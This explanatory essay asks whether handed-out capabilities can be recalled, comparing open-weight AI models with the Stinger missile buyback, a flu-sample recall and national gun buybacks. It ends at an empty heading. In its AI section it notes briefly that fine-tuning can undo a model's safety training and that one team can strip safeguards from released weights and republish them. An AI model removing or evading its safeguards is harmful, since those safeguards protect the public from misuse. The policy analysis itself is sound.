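# Can a dangerous capability be recalled once it has been handed out?

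## What it means to recall a capability

Governments supply allies with missiles, laboratories send out virus samples, and companies publish AI models. Some of them later want back what they gave out. A capability is what a holder can do with a weapon, a piece of knowledge or an AI model. A recall is any act after a transfer that takes a capability away from its holders by recovering, disabling or destroying what they hold. Taking the object does not always remove the capability, because a man whose rifle the police seize may still be free to buy another. A missile can also stop being a threat while it remains in the holder's hands, if its battery is dead and only the supplier makes new ones.

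Whether a recall would work matters most before the transfer, while the owner can still refuse. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described the general difficulty in 1980: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in *The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma, technological determinism*, 2018). Once the need is plain, he argued, change has become slow and expensive. A law review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, finds this problem real but less severe than Collingridge suggested. Civil aviation and nuclear power proved manageable, partly because a fairly small number of competent organisations run the dangerous equipment, and pollution rules have tended to control pollution eventually. But the article counts late control as a success only if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime. A transfer that nobody can undo fails that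 condition, and a wide release also means that the capability is no longer limited to a small number of competent operators.

The same problem arises in AI policy. In 2024, NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, reported on AI models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are widely available. It warned that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might emerge only after the models had been released, and that a restriction works best on models that developers have not yet widely released.

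### What changes hands

An object is the simplest thing to hand over. Missiles, guns and warheads are countable, and each is in one place at a time. A supplier can track exported arms through end-use monitoring, which means checking after delivery that the recipient still holds the arms and uses them as agreed.

Knowledge is harder to recall, because the receiver cannot give it back in any useful sense. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two scholars of nuclear weapons quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, divide it into explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be expressed in words or symbols, so documents and computer files can store and copy it. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and in person, and that written instructions do not convey. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis describes how the United States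 set up a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952 and gave its designers all the explicit knowledge from Los Alamos, where the first bombs were developed. Their first two tests failed, one so badly that the tower holding the device was left standing. They were also trying novel materials and designs, so missing skill is probably not the whole explanation. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower and more expensive but is unlikely to stop it.

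A capability that seems to depend on the tacit knowledge of a few experts can also end up as a product for sale. Dennis's example is PCR, the standard method for copying DNA. Each laboratory once needed a technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now buys a machine instead.

A supplier that offers a capability as a service keeps the capability and lets others use it. Withdrawing permission ends that use, but customers keep whatever they have already got from it.

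A developer can release an AI model as a file or as a service. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) describes a model's weights as billions or trillions of numerical dials that an algorithm adjusts during training until the model can predict text. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download. One example is Kimi K3, a set of 2.8 trillion numbers that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on July 27, 2026, according to *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026). A hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on its provider's servers, and people use it over the internet.

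Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, gives the example of adapting a model to take medical notes. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that a developer adds to keep a model from helping with harmful tasks. For instance, a developer might train a model to refuse when someone asks how to build a weapon. Fine-tuning can undo that training. Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes someone who has the model's weights to undo a safeguard.

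A weights file is an unusual kind of explicit knowledge because people can use it without understanding anything in it. Building a bomb from a blueprint still takes a workshop full of skilled people, while using a weights file mostly takes hardware. However, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so fewer people can exploit one than can download it. They add that a single professional team can strip out the safeguards and republish the result for everyone else.

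Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list the powers of a developer that hosts its own model: it can monitor use, limit it, investigate abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards and discontinue the model. It loses all of these powers over a copy that somebody has downloaded. This is why a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one, an asymmetry that Tse and colleagues treat as a defining feature of open weights. They advise developers to consider the reversible steps first. As an example, they cite GLM-5.3, which the Chinese developer Z.AI gave to vetted security partners to test in controlled settings, then made more widely accessible, and released as open weights only after safety evaluations. Z.AI co-wrote the framework, so this is a company's account of its own conduct.

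A capability can spread even from a hosted model, for example through distillation. This means training another model on the hosted model's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities. Closing the customer's account afterwards does not affect the new model. Distillation is one route of diffusion, the spread of a capability to more holders. Diffusion also happens through copying, resale, theft and independent development.

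### Four ways of taking it away

One way to recall a capability is to recover the object that provides it. Soldiers or police can seize the object, the holder can return it, or the supplier can buy it back. The United States tried a buyback programme for the Stinger missiles it had given Afghan fighters, paying holders to surrender them. Stingers are man-portable air defence systems (MANPADS), anti-aircraft missiles that one person can carry and fire. Recovery suits things that exist in one place at a time. It is less suited to files, because a person who hands one over may have kept other copies.

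**Disabling a capability remotely** requires a means of control that the supplier arranges before the transfer. The provider of a hosted model has this automatically. Weapons need a technical lock, a device or design feature built in before transfer that stops use without permission or outside set limits. The best-known example is the permissive action link, a coded lock that keeps anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. A supplier that keeps the code to itself can leave the weapon in someone else's bunker and still control whether it works.

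A capability can be left to lapse, since parts wear out, permissions expire and skills fade. Dennis calls nuclear weapons fragile objects because keeping them in existence takes a support system that costs millions, if not billions, of dollars a year. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that disarmament becomes hard to reverse when a country dismantles the whole system around the weapons, including its institutions and the tacit knowledge of its staff.

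Files also decay, and more than people tend to assume. Baker, Shah and colleagues report in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* (2005) that CD-ROMs sold as good for decades often last two to five years. In their model, data on two mirrored disks has a 79% chance of being lost within 50 years if nobody checks the disks, and a 0.8% chance if someone checks them three times a year. So a neglected file may well be lost, but a holder who cares about it can prevent this with very little work.

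**Better defences might make a capability useless.** This is strictly a substitute for recall, since the holders keep everything they had. Bengio and colleagues give the example of DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check what customers ask for, so that a dangerous design does not become a dangerous sample. Tse and colleagues see measures across the wider ecosystem as the remaining option when a developer discovers, after publishing a model's weights, that the model is too dangerous. It is unclear how much protection such measures would provide, and Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence that most of them work against AI risks.

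### One surviving copy

Suppose that N people hold a file, and that each of them, independently of the rest, gives up every copy with probability c. The chance that all of them do so is c multiplied by itself N times, or c^N, so the chance that at least one copy survives is

1 − c^N

Suppose each of N = 500 holders independently complies with a recall with probability c = 0.99, which is a generous assumption. The probability that all of them comply is c^N, or about 0.0066, so the probability that at least one copy survives is about 99.3%. At the same rate of compliance, 69 holders are enough to make a surviving copy as likely as not. For a 95% chance of clearing all 500, each holder's chance of failing to comply could be no more than about 1 in 10,000.

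The same calculation applies to missiles, but the result matters much less. If 500 holders have one missile each, about five missiles remain on average after the recall. Even five is too many, but the supplier has removed 99% of the stock, and each remaining missile can be fired only once. With files, about five holders also remain, and any one of them can restore the full supply by putting the file back online. The share recovered is therefore a sensible measure of success for objects, but for files the main question is whether anyone still has a copy.

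This slightly understates the value of partial recalls of files. The formula gives the chance that a copy survives, but a surviving copy may sit forgotten on a hard drive, where nobody uses or shares it. Bengio and colleagues also note that when hosting sites take a model down, many casual malicious users face a significant barrier, though motivated people can still find it.

The larger weakness is the assumption that copies are lost independently. Baker and colleagues warn archivists, who want at least one copy to survive, that copies tend to fail together. All the copies may depend on one licence server, one encryption key, or one administrator who can delete them all. Allowing for linked failures, using a factor from earlier work on disk arrays, raises the risk of loss in the paper's model from 0.8% to 7.8%. Such shared dependencies can help anyone attempting a recall. If all 500 holders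 need the same server, and the supplier has a 99% chance of shutting it down for good, the chance that a usable copy survives is 1% instead of 99.3%.

Links between holders can also make a complete recall less likely. When a recall is public, everyone learns at once that the file is worth keeping, and one person who refuses can resupply those who complied. For any given average rate of compliance, a complete recall is also less likely than the formula gives when some holders are more likely to comply than others, even if they act independently. If 499 are certain to comply and one is certain to refuse, average compliance is 99.8%, but the recall fails every time.

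A 2005 recall shows what it takes to succeed despite these odds. Test kits containing H2N2, the influenza virus that caused the 1957–58 pandemic, had gone by mistake to 4,614 laboratories in 18 countries, according to the corrected count in CIDRAP News' *All H2N2 flu virus samples destroyed, CDC says* (2005). Before the mistake became public, the College of American Pathologists, which had sent out kits, wrote to the laboratories asking them to destroy the samples. One missing sample turned up at the airport in Beirut, according to CIDRAP News' *H2N2 flu virus samples all found, most destroyed* (2005). By May 3 the organisations behind the kits had accounted for every sample and reported them all destroyed.

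If each laboratory had complied independently with a probability of 99%, the chance of all of them complying would have been less than one in a billion billion. For even odds, each laboratory could have failed no more than about once in 6,700 times. But the laboratories were on a mailing list, had little reason to keep a flu sample from a test kit, and were all answering the same kind of request from organisations that test their work. The evidence is weak in one respect, because it consists of written confirmations from the laboratories themselves, as CDC's *Destruction of influenza A (H2N2) proficiency testing samples* (2005) makes clear. CORDIS's *Laboratories worldwide destroy lethal virus samples* (2005) cautioned during the recall that nobody could guarantee tracing every sample. Still, apart from the number of holders, the conditions for this recall were about as favourable as one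 could design.

### Seven questions

The same questions apply to a missile, a blueprint or a model.

1. How many holders were there? At a fixed rate of compliance, every additional holder lowers the chance of a complete recall.
2. Were they known? The flu recall began with a list of customers. A developer that publishes weights cannot see who ends up using them.
3. Did they want to keep it? A laboratory with an unwanted sample and a fighter with a working missile will answer the same letter differently.
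4. Could they copy it? If so, getting one copy back proves little.
5. Did it decay, and could the holders prevent that by themselves?
6. Did it depend on the supplier, for parts, codes, servers or permission? Such dependence lets one decision reach every holder at once.
7. Could they replace it, by buying from someone else, stealing it or developing their own? Tse and colleagues regard the added risk of an open model as minimal if it only repeats what is already cheap and available elsewhere. By the same reasoning, recalling such a model would achieve very little, even if the recall reached every copy.

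## Buying Stinger missiles back from Afghan fighters

Soviet troops occupied Afghanistan from 1979 to 1989, and the CIA armed the Afghans who fought them. It first supplied the SA-7, an early Soviet-designed MANPADS. The fighters complained that the SA-7 was unreliable, according to a March 1986 Washington Post report, *U.S. Sends New Arms to Rebels*. A group of conservative senators had told President Reagan that American Stingers, which home in on an aircraft's heat and are hard to fool with flares, could make the Afghans three to ten times as good at bringing down Soviet aircraft. The first Stingers reached the fighters later in 1986.

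Some US officials foresaw risks in the transfer. The CIA opposed it because it feared that the Soviet Union would retaliate against Pakistan, the base for the supply effort, according to a 2001 account in the online magazine Slate. Senator Dennis DeConcini worried that the fighters might share the missiles with terrorists. In 1987, Afghan sources privately told the Christian Science Monitor that US military planners expected some missiles to go astray (*Afghan resistance stung by charges of arms trafficking to Iran*).

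Pakistan's military intelligence service, Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), distributed the missiles and favoured some commanders over others. The main recipient was Gulbuddin Hekmatyar, a radical Islamist, according to *CIA Buying Back Missiles It Once Gave Away* (Schmetzer, 1992). Ahmed Shah Massoud, one of the war's fiercest commanders but one whom ISI distrusted, got eight, according to Steve Coll's *Ghost Wars*, a history of the CIA in Afghanistan that draws on hundreds of interviews. Coll writes that the CIA recorded serial numbers and so kept a fairly close count of the missiles it gave away, but could not audit them once they were in Afghanistan. It therefore had no reliable record of who held them.

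Soviet forces left Afghanistan in early 1989. By that summer the United States was ending Stinger deliveries or cutting them sharply, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Spurred by Soviet Buildup, U.S. to Boost Aid to Afghan Rebels*. According to the military news site StrategyPage (2002), 500 or more missiles were still unfired at that point.

### The offer

President George H. W. Bush, and Clinton after him, authorised a secret programme, Operation MIAS (for "missing-in-action Stingers"), to buy the missiles from anyone who had them. Slate dates its start to 1993, but that must be too late, because Schmetzer reported from the Pakistani border city of Peshawar in December 1992 that it had been running for nearly two years. ISI, the Pakistani intelligence service that had chosen the original recipients, did most of the buying and earned a commission on each missile.

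Early results were poor. Western intelligence sources told Schmetzer the success rate was "not good". In March 1994 the Washington Post reported failures, miscalculations and wasted money, citing Pakistani and American intelligence sources. The Roanoke Times ran the same story as *Blunders Alleged in Plan to Recover U.S. Stingers* (1994).

Buyers offered two or three times what the missile had cost, but Abdul Haq, a guerrilla leader, told Schmetzer that most commanders would not sell because a man who gave up a Stinger for money lost prestige. Coll writes that commanders were willing to sell a few years later, when aircraft mattered little in the civil war that followed the Soviet departure. Both accounts may be right, since the price had also gone up in the meantime.

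Relying on ISI also limited the CIA's reach, because ISI had few connections in northern Afghanistan and had bought few missiles there. In September 1996 Gary Schroen, the CIA's station chief in Islamabad, flew to Kabul to ask Massoud for help. Massoud still had all eight of his Stingers. He agreed to sell them and to collect others from commanders he knew, and the CIA planned to send a transport plane once he had enough to justify the trip. Less than a week after Schroen left, the Taliban, the Islamist movement that already held much of the south and west, drove Massoud out of Kabul.

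### How many came back

The programme remains secret, and most of the published figures conflict. The website Rare Historical Photos, a weak source, repeats the claim that the CIA sent 2,300 missiles and spent $55 million to recover about 300. The Small Arms Survey's *MANPADS Proliferation Reduction by Design* (2015) puts the number recovered at "only a few dozen", based on a single report from 2001. Some of the prices come from reporting at the time, such as Hanley's *Deadly Stinger a Black Market Favorite* (1993).

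| | Figure | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles sent | 2,000 to 2,500 | Coll |
| | 2,300 | Rare Historical Photos |
| | about 1,000 | Roanoke Times, Slate |
| Money | tens of millions of dollars | Coll |
| | $65 million | Roanoke Times, Slate |
| | $55 million | Rare Historical Photos |
| Price per missile | up to about $70,000 (1992) | Schmetzer |
| | $68,000 (1993) | Hanley |
| | $80,000 to $150,000 (mid-1990s) | Coll |
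| | $100,000 to perhaps $200,000 | Slate |
| Recovered | a few dozen | Small Arms Survey |
| | about 300 | Rare Historical Photos |
| | "a fraction" (by March 1994) | Roanoke Times |
| Still at large | about 600 (1996) | Coll |

Some later summaries give $10 million as the sum Congress set aside when the programme began in 1990. This could have been the first instalment of the $65 million.

Coll is the best source for the number sent. He reports an estimate of just over 2,000, from a sheet of paper that Schroen showed Massoud. Slate's figure of 1,000 is the sum of 300 missiles shipped in 1986 and 700 in 1987. Deliveries continued after 1987 (Massoud got his eight in 1991), which could account for part of the difference.

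The CIA estimated that 600 Stingers were still at large in 1996, but subtracting that from the 2,000 supplied does not give the number recovered. The Afghans may have fired most of the other 1,400 at Soviet aircraft. American officials were not sure how many had been fired, as a Los Angeles Times editorial, *On Stinger Trail*, complained in 1992.

The budget gives a rough check on how many missiles the CIA bought back. At $100,000 each, $65 million would buy 650 missiles. If the CIA had spent all of it on 50 missiles, each would have cost $1.3 million, far above any reported price. Congress may have approved money that the CIA never spent. But Coll writes that the cash paid for Stingers in the mid-1990s rivalled what the rest of the US government gave Afghanistan in humanitarian aid, which is hard to reconcile with a few dozen purchases. Paying $55 million for 300 missiles works out at about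 $183,000 each, high but within the range of reported prices. A total in the low hundreds therefore seems most likely, though it could easily be proved wrong if the classified files are released. If the CIA had 300 back by 1996 and 600 were still out, it had recovered about a third of the leftover missiles.

Rare Historical Photos also repeats a claim that most of the leftover missiles eventually came back. Later counts are lower, but this is weak evidence of recovery, because a missile can also drop out of a count when somebody smuggles it abroad or writes it off as no longer working. In October 2001 US intelligence estimated that the Taliban had about 100, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Troops Could Face Missiles U.S. Sent Afghanistan in ‘80s*. A year later someone involved in new purchases told the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that more than 200 were missing.

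### What the offer did to the price

A police officer who had fled Kabul told Schmetzer that Najibullah, the president Moscow had left in power there, used to buy Stingers from his enemies for $10,000 each. By the end of 1992 they were selling for $50,000 to $70,000. *CIA Trying to Buy Back Stingers from Afghans* (Stars and Stripes, 1992) reported that some holders were asking up to five times the $25,000 to $35,000 the US government had paid, and that members of Congress balked. A year later, Hanley reported, the CIA was offering $68,000 while Pakistani newspapers put the price in the local arms markets above $200,000.

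A buyback can push up prices. After the United States stopped deliveries, few new Stingers were coming onto this market. A rich buyer who wants every missile greatly increases demand, and each purchase makes the remaining missiles scarcer. A holder who expects the next offer to be higher does better by waiting. He can also use the CIA's price as a floor when he bargains with other buyers.

It is less clear how much of the price rise the CIA caused. The Arms Control Association's *Countering the MANPADS Threat* blames large CIA payouts for bidding wars that drove black-market prices to $100,000 or more. Schmetzer linked the early rise to the end of American and Soviet military supplies. The CIA also had many rival buyers. Hanley reported that US agents caught people trying to get Stingers for the Medellín drug cartel, the IRA, Iran and Croatian separatists, and that a Chechen envoy was murdered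 in London in 1993 while trying to buy hundreds of them. One advantage of a high price is that some of these buyers could not afford it.

The more serious objection is that sellers could spend the money on other weapons. Alan Kuperman, who published a history of the Stinger transfer in *Political Science Quarterly* in 1999, told Slate that they could "buy themselves cheaper anti-aircraft missiles and other weaponry". Early MANPADS cost several thousand dollars on the black market, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Man-Portable Air Defense System (MANPADS) Proliferation*. A seller who received $100,000 for one Stinger could buy 20 of them at $5,000 each. They would be worse missiles, but airliners have no defences against those either, so the CIA's purchase could leave the seller better armed than before. Coll adds that the purchases delivered boxes of cash to the warlords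 who were then destroying Afghan cities.

### Missiles and designs beyond reach

Some Stingers had reached Iran years before the CIA offered to buy them back. Yunis Khalis, a guerrilla leader, said that Iranian border guards seized nine in May 1987 when an arms convoy strayed into Iran, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported. Iran later offered to return the other weapons but kept the Stingers. According to an account in the Christian Science Monitor, two commanders from Khalis's own faction instead sold Iran up to 16 for $1 million. Hamid Gul, who ran ISI at the time, gave an account similar to Khalis's but put the number at 16 or more, and said that Pakistan tried to get them back and failed, according to the Iran Times. Abdul Haq put the number at 24. By October 1987, about a year after the first deliveries to the Afghans, Iranian forces were firing Stingers at American helicopters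 in the Persian Gulf, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *The CIA's leaking pipeline*.

Other Stingers ended up farther away. Hanley cites American officials who said in 1988 that Qatar had bought Stingers on the black market, and Russian reports that Islamist rebels in Tajikistan shot down a fighter-bomber with one in 1993. Kuperman's list of countries that acquired them also includes Somalia, Iraq and North Korea.

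Recovering a missile does not stop anyone who has already copied its design. In October 1987, the commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that Iran was already building its own version, but he gave no details, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Claims to Be Building Its Own Stinger Missiles*. The evidence about China is better. US intelligence concluded in late 1991 that Pakistan had passed Stingers to China, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pakistan Sent Stingers to China, U.S. Aides Say* (1992), and one foreign intelligence service reportedly believed that China had combined the design with that of a Soviet missile. Pakistan denied the transfer. Slate's claim that the Soviet SA-14 is a virtual copy of the Stinger, based on data stolen from the Greek army, looks wrong. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the SA-14 entered Soviet service in 1974, well before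 the Stinger was in use.

### Did old batteries disarm the rest?

A Stinger needs a battery unit that powers the missile before launch and cools its heat sensor. In 2001, with American helicopters about to fly over Afghanistan, military and intelligence sources told reporters that these units lasted only four or five years, so any the Taliban still had would be useless. But Kuperman had obtained a declassified Pentagon document that gave a shelf life of at least 10 years, with 98–99% reliability. Clifford Beal, the editor of *Jane's Defence Weekly*, told the Los Angeles Times that American officials had tested some recovered Stingers and found them still viable.

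StrategyPage discounted reports that the CIA had got some old missiles to work by fitting new batteries. It argued that the CIA could get the proper battery units, but an Afghan commander could not improvise one from shop batteries. It added that the rocket motor was reliable for only about 15 years. A later StrategyPage article (2010) argued that the missiles were useless unless someone replaced most of their components, and that Pakistan had never shown it could do this.

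Part of the disagreement may come from confusing a battery's shelf life with its running time. According to the Small Arms Survey, this type of battery can remain usable in storage for decades, but once activated, a Stinger's battery provides power for 45 seconds and then needs replacing. A fighter who switches on his missile but never gets a shot has still used up a battery, and without a supplier he will eventually run out. This need for new batteries is an accidental form of the control that some designers now propose to build into MANPADS.

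By the Pentagon's figure, missiles shipped in 1986 and 1987 should mostly have worked until at least 1996 or 1997, so the CIA was buying working missiles for most of the 1990s. By late 2001 they were reaching the 15-year limit that StrategyPage gives for the motor. No Stinger had brought down an American aircraft in Afghanistan by January 2005, according to RFE/RL (2005). This is consistent with the remaining missiles failing, although American aircraft also carried decoys and often flew at night. If most of the 600 did expire in storage, age took more of them out of use than the CIA's buyback did.

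The buying continued anyway. In April 2002 the *Financial Times* reported a covert British and American operation to buy back Stingers and British-made Blowpipes, which StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2002) called an overreaction to the discovery of one Stinger. Dawn's source said that US forces had recovered 26 around Kandahar for $120,000 each. In January 2005 the Afghan intelligence service offered to buy Stingers whether or not they worked, according to The Himalayan Times' *Kabul to buy US-made Stinger missiles*. Such an offer tends to attract broken missiles first, since a working one is worth more to its owner. Rahul Bedi of *Jane's* doubted that it would bring in many missiles, working or broken, because anyone willing to sell could have done so earlier. By then, a separate UN disarmament programme had collected four Stingers and many more SA-7s.

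### Iraq and Libya

In Iraq the United States tried to recover missiles it had not supplied. Looters took thousands of Soviet-designed MANPADS from government depots after Saddam Hussein fell in 2003. American soldiers in Baghdad initially paid $500 for a complete system and $250 for a launcher, according to the Arms Control Association, and prices later reached $10,000 for the more advanced types. By June 2005 the buyback programme had spent $457,225 of its $1.5 million budget.

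The Federation of American Scientists' *Iraq's Looted Arms Depots* reports that the buyback in Iraq collected 317 missiles between May and October 2003. More than 200 apparently came from one Iraqi, who had bought them from others and resold them to the soldiers for $250 each. In November 2004, American defence intelligence analysts estimated that 4,000 missiles were still missing. Those figures imply that the buyback had recovered about 7% of the missiles, although the true share must be somewhat higher because collection continued after October 2003.

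Low American prices avoided the enormous payments of the Afghan programme, but other buyers could easily outbid them. According to unconfirmed reports, al Qaeda cells paid twice the American price, which would have been $1,000 at the original rate of $500. The Arms Control Association thinks larger rewards would have been prudent, but doubts they would have brought in many more missiles, since collection programmes rarely recover more than a fraction of the weapons in circulation.

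Libya had the largest MANPADS stockpile of any country that did not make the missiles, and anti-government forces looted it in 2011. The United States committed over $40 million to international programmes for securing these and other conventional weapons, according to the Small Arms Survey. *Defense News* reported in April 2012 that 5,000 Libyan MANPADS had been secured, according to a headline listed by the Federation of American Scientists. That is far more than anyone recovered in Afghanistan or Iraq, but "secured" can include missiles that never left a depot. In February 2012 the Associated Press reported that 43 anti-aircraft missiles had been found across the border in Algeria.

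Governments that still hold their own missiles have given up many more. According to the Arms Control Association, the State Department helped destroy over 21,000 in at least 18 countries between 2001 and 2007, most of them old models from national inventories. But governments can change their minds. Nicaragua agreed in 2003 to destroy all 2,000 of its SA-7s and stopped halfway, partly because it was getting no compensation. Its president later offered to destroy more in exchange for helicopters and medical supplies.

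## Buying back civilian guns in Australia, New Zealand and Canada

The CIA could offer Afghan commanders money for their Stingers, but it could not make keeping one a crime or stop other buyers from outbidding it. A government that buys guns from its own citizens can ban a gun, pay the owner a fixed price, block imports of replacements and prosecute anyone who keeps the gun after a deadline. These powers should give a buyback its best chance of recalling a weapon.

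### Australia after Port Arthur

In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Australia's leaders developed the National Firearms Agreement within 12 days, according to The Daily Aus' *NSW becomes first state to roll out gun buyback scheme*. Every state and territory agreed to ban most owners from having self-loading rifles, self-loading shotguns and pump-action shotguns, to register all guns, and to license only people with a genuine reason to own a gun. The federal government banned imports of the prohibited types and paid for a buyback with a one-year increase in the health-care levy on incomes. Owners had about a year to hand in their guns at prices based on market value, after which they risked prosecution.

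Australian owners surrendered about 650,000 guns and were paid roughly A$320 million, or about A$500 a gun. The New South Wales Government's *National Gun Buyback Scheme in NSW* puts the total at more than 700,000, probably because it includes guns surrendered without payment.

The share of Australia's guns that the buyback collected is uncertain, because several states had not registered ordinary rifles and shotguns before 1996. The economists Andrew Leigh and Christine Neill put it at about a fifth, which implies that Australians had owned about 3.3 million guns. Others say a third, which implies about 2 million.

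Australia now has many more guns than it did just after the buyback. Australians legally owned a record 4.1 million in December 2025, which the NSW Government says is more than before Port Arthur. The population has also grown, from about 18 million to about 28 million. There are now about 15 legal guns for every 100 people, compared with 18 in 1996 by the higher estimate of the total then, or 11 by the lower, so it is unclear whether guns per person have risen or fallen.

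Most of the newer guns fire more slowly, because the ban on self-loading rifles is still in force. The programme's lasting effect was to take away most civilians' ability to fire many shots quickly, and an owner could spend the compensation on a bolt-action rifle without regaining it.

### The dispute over deaths

Simon Chapman and colleagues, in *Australia's 1996 gun law reforms* (2006), found that Australia had 13 mass shootings over the 18 years leading up to the reforms, but not one in the ten years that followed. At the old rate, Australia could have expected about seven in that decade. If mass shootings are independent of one another, the chance of seeing none would have been less than 1 in 1,000. But they may not be independent, since one killer can inspire another, and the laws came just after the worst shooting of the period. New Zealand's record also makes it harder to credit the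 reforms. Samara McPhedran and Jeanine Baker pointed out in *Mass Shootings in Australia and New Zealand* (2011) that New Zealand had also gone more than a decade without a mass shooting, although it had not banned the same guns. It did not have another until 2019.

Most gun deaths in Australia are suicides, and the main dispute about them concerns a decline that began before the law. Chapman and colleagues found that the firearm suicide rate fell by about 3% a year before the reforms and about 7% a year afterwards. The firearm homicide rate also fell faster after the reforms, but that change was small enough to be due to chance.

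Baker and McPhedran used similar data in *Gun Laws and Sudden Death* (2007). They projected the trends from before 1996 forward and checked whether later deaths came in below the projection. Firearm homicides did not. Firearm suicides did, but suicides by other methods had also started to fall, so they doubted that the gun laws were the reason. Wang-Sheng Lee and Sandy Suardi tried a different test in *The Australian Firearms Buyback and Its Effect on Gun Deaths* (2010). They searched the data for any sudden change in trend without assuming when it should occur, and found no sign of a large effect from the laws. (Neither side was neutral: Chapman had campaigned for gun control, while Baker and McPhedran were active in shooting organisations.)

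In *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?* (2010), Leigh and Neill dealt with the trend better by comparing states, since owners in some states had handed in many more guns per person than owners in others. A national trend, such as better treatment for depression, should affect all the states in roughly the same way, so it cannot easily explain why deaths fell most where people gave up the most guns. Leigh and Neill estimated that the buyback cut firearm suicides by almost 80%, with no significant change in deaths by other means. Their estimate for firearm homicides was about as large but much less certain. The comparison is weakened by the fact that Australia has only eight states and territories. An 80% fall also seems implausibly large for a programme that removed perhaps a fifth of the guns, although it may have removed them from the homes where they posed the most risk.

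Chapman later became more cautious. In a 2016 paper in *JAMA* that extended the data to 2013, he and two colleagues found that suicides and homicides without guns declined even more steeply than those with guns. They concluded that they could not tell whether the reforms caused the fall in gun deaths. The evidence that the reforms prevented some suicides is reasonably good, mostly because of the comparison between states, while the evidence on homicide is weak. Even a clear result would not separate the buyback's effect from that of the bans, licensing and registration introduced at the same time.

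### New Zealand's missing total

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. New Zealand's Parliament banned most semi-automatic guns within a month, and police bought them back from July to December. Police had counted about 56,000 guns when the scheme closed, and the count later rose to about 61,000. Owners received more than NZ$100 million.

The police could not say what share of the banned guns this was. New Zealand licensed gun owners but had stopped registering ordinary rifles and shotguns in 1983. It kept records of some military-style semi-automatics, but most of the newly banned guns were not on any list. Estimates of the total number of banned guns ranged from about 55,000 to more than 170,000.

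The lowest estimate must be wrong, because the police collected more guns than that. The other estimates lead to very different verdicts on the same 61,000 guns:

| Banned guns assumed to exist | Share recovered | Still with owners |
|---|---|---|
| 65,000 | 94% | 4,000 |
| 100,000 | 61% | 39,000 |
| 170,000 | 36% | 109,000 |

The government could call New Zealand's buyback a success while the Council of Licensed Firearms Owners, a lobby group, called it a failure, and nobody could tell who was right from the number of guns collected. The country's Auditor-General concluded in 2020 that the police had managed the scheme well, but that nobody knew how many of the banned guns remained in circulation. New Zealand opened a full gun register in 2023, too late to help answer that question.

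### Canada: declared, claimed and destroyed

Canada has banned about 2,500 types of firearm since May 2020, including the AR-15 and the Ruger Mini-14, according to Bronskill (2026) of the Canadian Press. It had scrapped its national register of ordinary rifles and shotguns in 2012, so the federal government had no current list of who owned models such as the Mini-14.

The latest official total appears in the Government of Canada's *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026), a news release from June. It reports that owners and businesses had "declared, collected, or destroyed" more than 142,000 guns. Most of these were still only entries on a form:

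| | Guns | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses, first phase | over 12,000 | destroyed |
| Businesses, second phase | over 61,900 | claimed |
| Individual owners | over 68,000 | declared, with collection under way |

So the government had confirmed the destruction of only about one in twelve. It promised final numbers after the programme's scheduled end in October. In November PolySeSouvient (2026), a gun-control group founded after the 1989 mass shooting in Montreal, complained that the number recovered was still unknown.

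Payments give a rough idea of how many guns the government bought from individuals. Rebel News' *Public Safety Canada lists $58.4 million in buyback payouts to gun owners* reports that total from a government disclosure, which does not state the period covered. Rebel News is a partisan outlet, so I treat the figure with some caution. In the first phase for businesses, the government paid over $22 million for over 12,000 guns, or about $1,800 each, according to the Government of Canada's *Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program for businesses re-opens* (2026). At the same average price, $58.4 million would pay for about 32,000 guns, a little under half of those that individuals declared. The true number could be quite different if private owners had cheaper guns or if more payments followed.

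The government budgeted for 136,000 guns from individual owners, who had declared 67,000, or 49%, by the end of March. PolySeSouvient infers that owners never declared at least half of the banned guns, but this relies on the 136,000 figure, a budget assumption that nobody can check without a register. In *WITHDRAW from the ASFCP*, a post for a gun owners' lobby group urging people to leave the programme, Wilson (2026) complains that the government's target moved from 136,000 to 151,000 and then 155,000. If the target was 155,000, the share declared would be 43%.

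Businesses responded much more strongly than individuals did. A dealer cannot legally sell banned rifles in Canada, so he loses almost nothing by taking the government's money for them. A private owner may be reluctant to give up his rifle because he has hunted with it for years or objects to the ban on principle.

PolySeSouvient reports that laws in Alberta and Saskatchewan also kept the programme from operating there, which left about 8,600 declared guns uncollected. These guns, which their owners had volunteered to give up, were about 13% of all those that individuals declared.

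The threat of prosecution has also receded. Earlier extensions of an amnesty had given owners until 30 October 2026 to comply, whether or not they wanted compensation. In March the Supreme Court agreed to hear a challenge to the 2020 ban, and the government then extended the amnesty until 90 days after the ruling, which it expects in 2027. PolySeSouvient counts this as the fourth extension. Owners who think the court may overturn the ban now have a good reason to keep their guns, although they have missed the chance to be paid for them.

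### Australia after Bondi Beach

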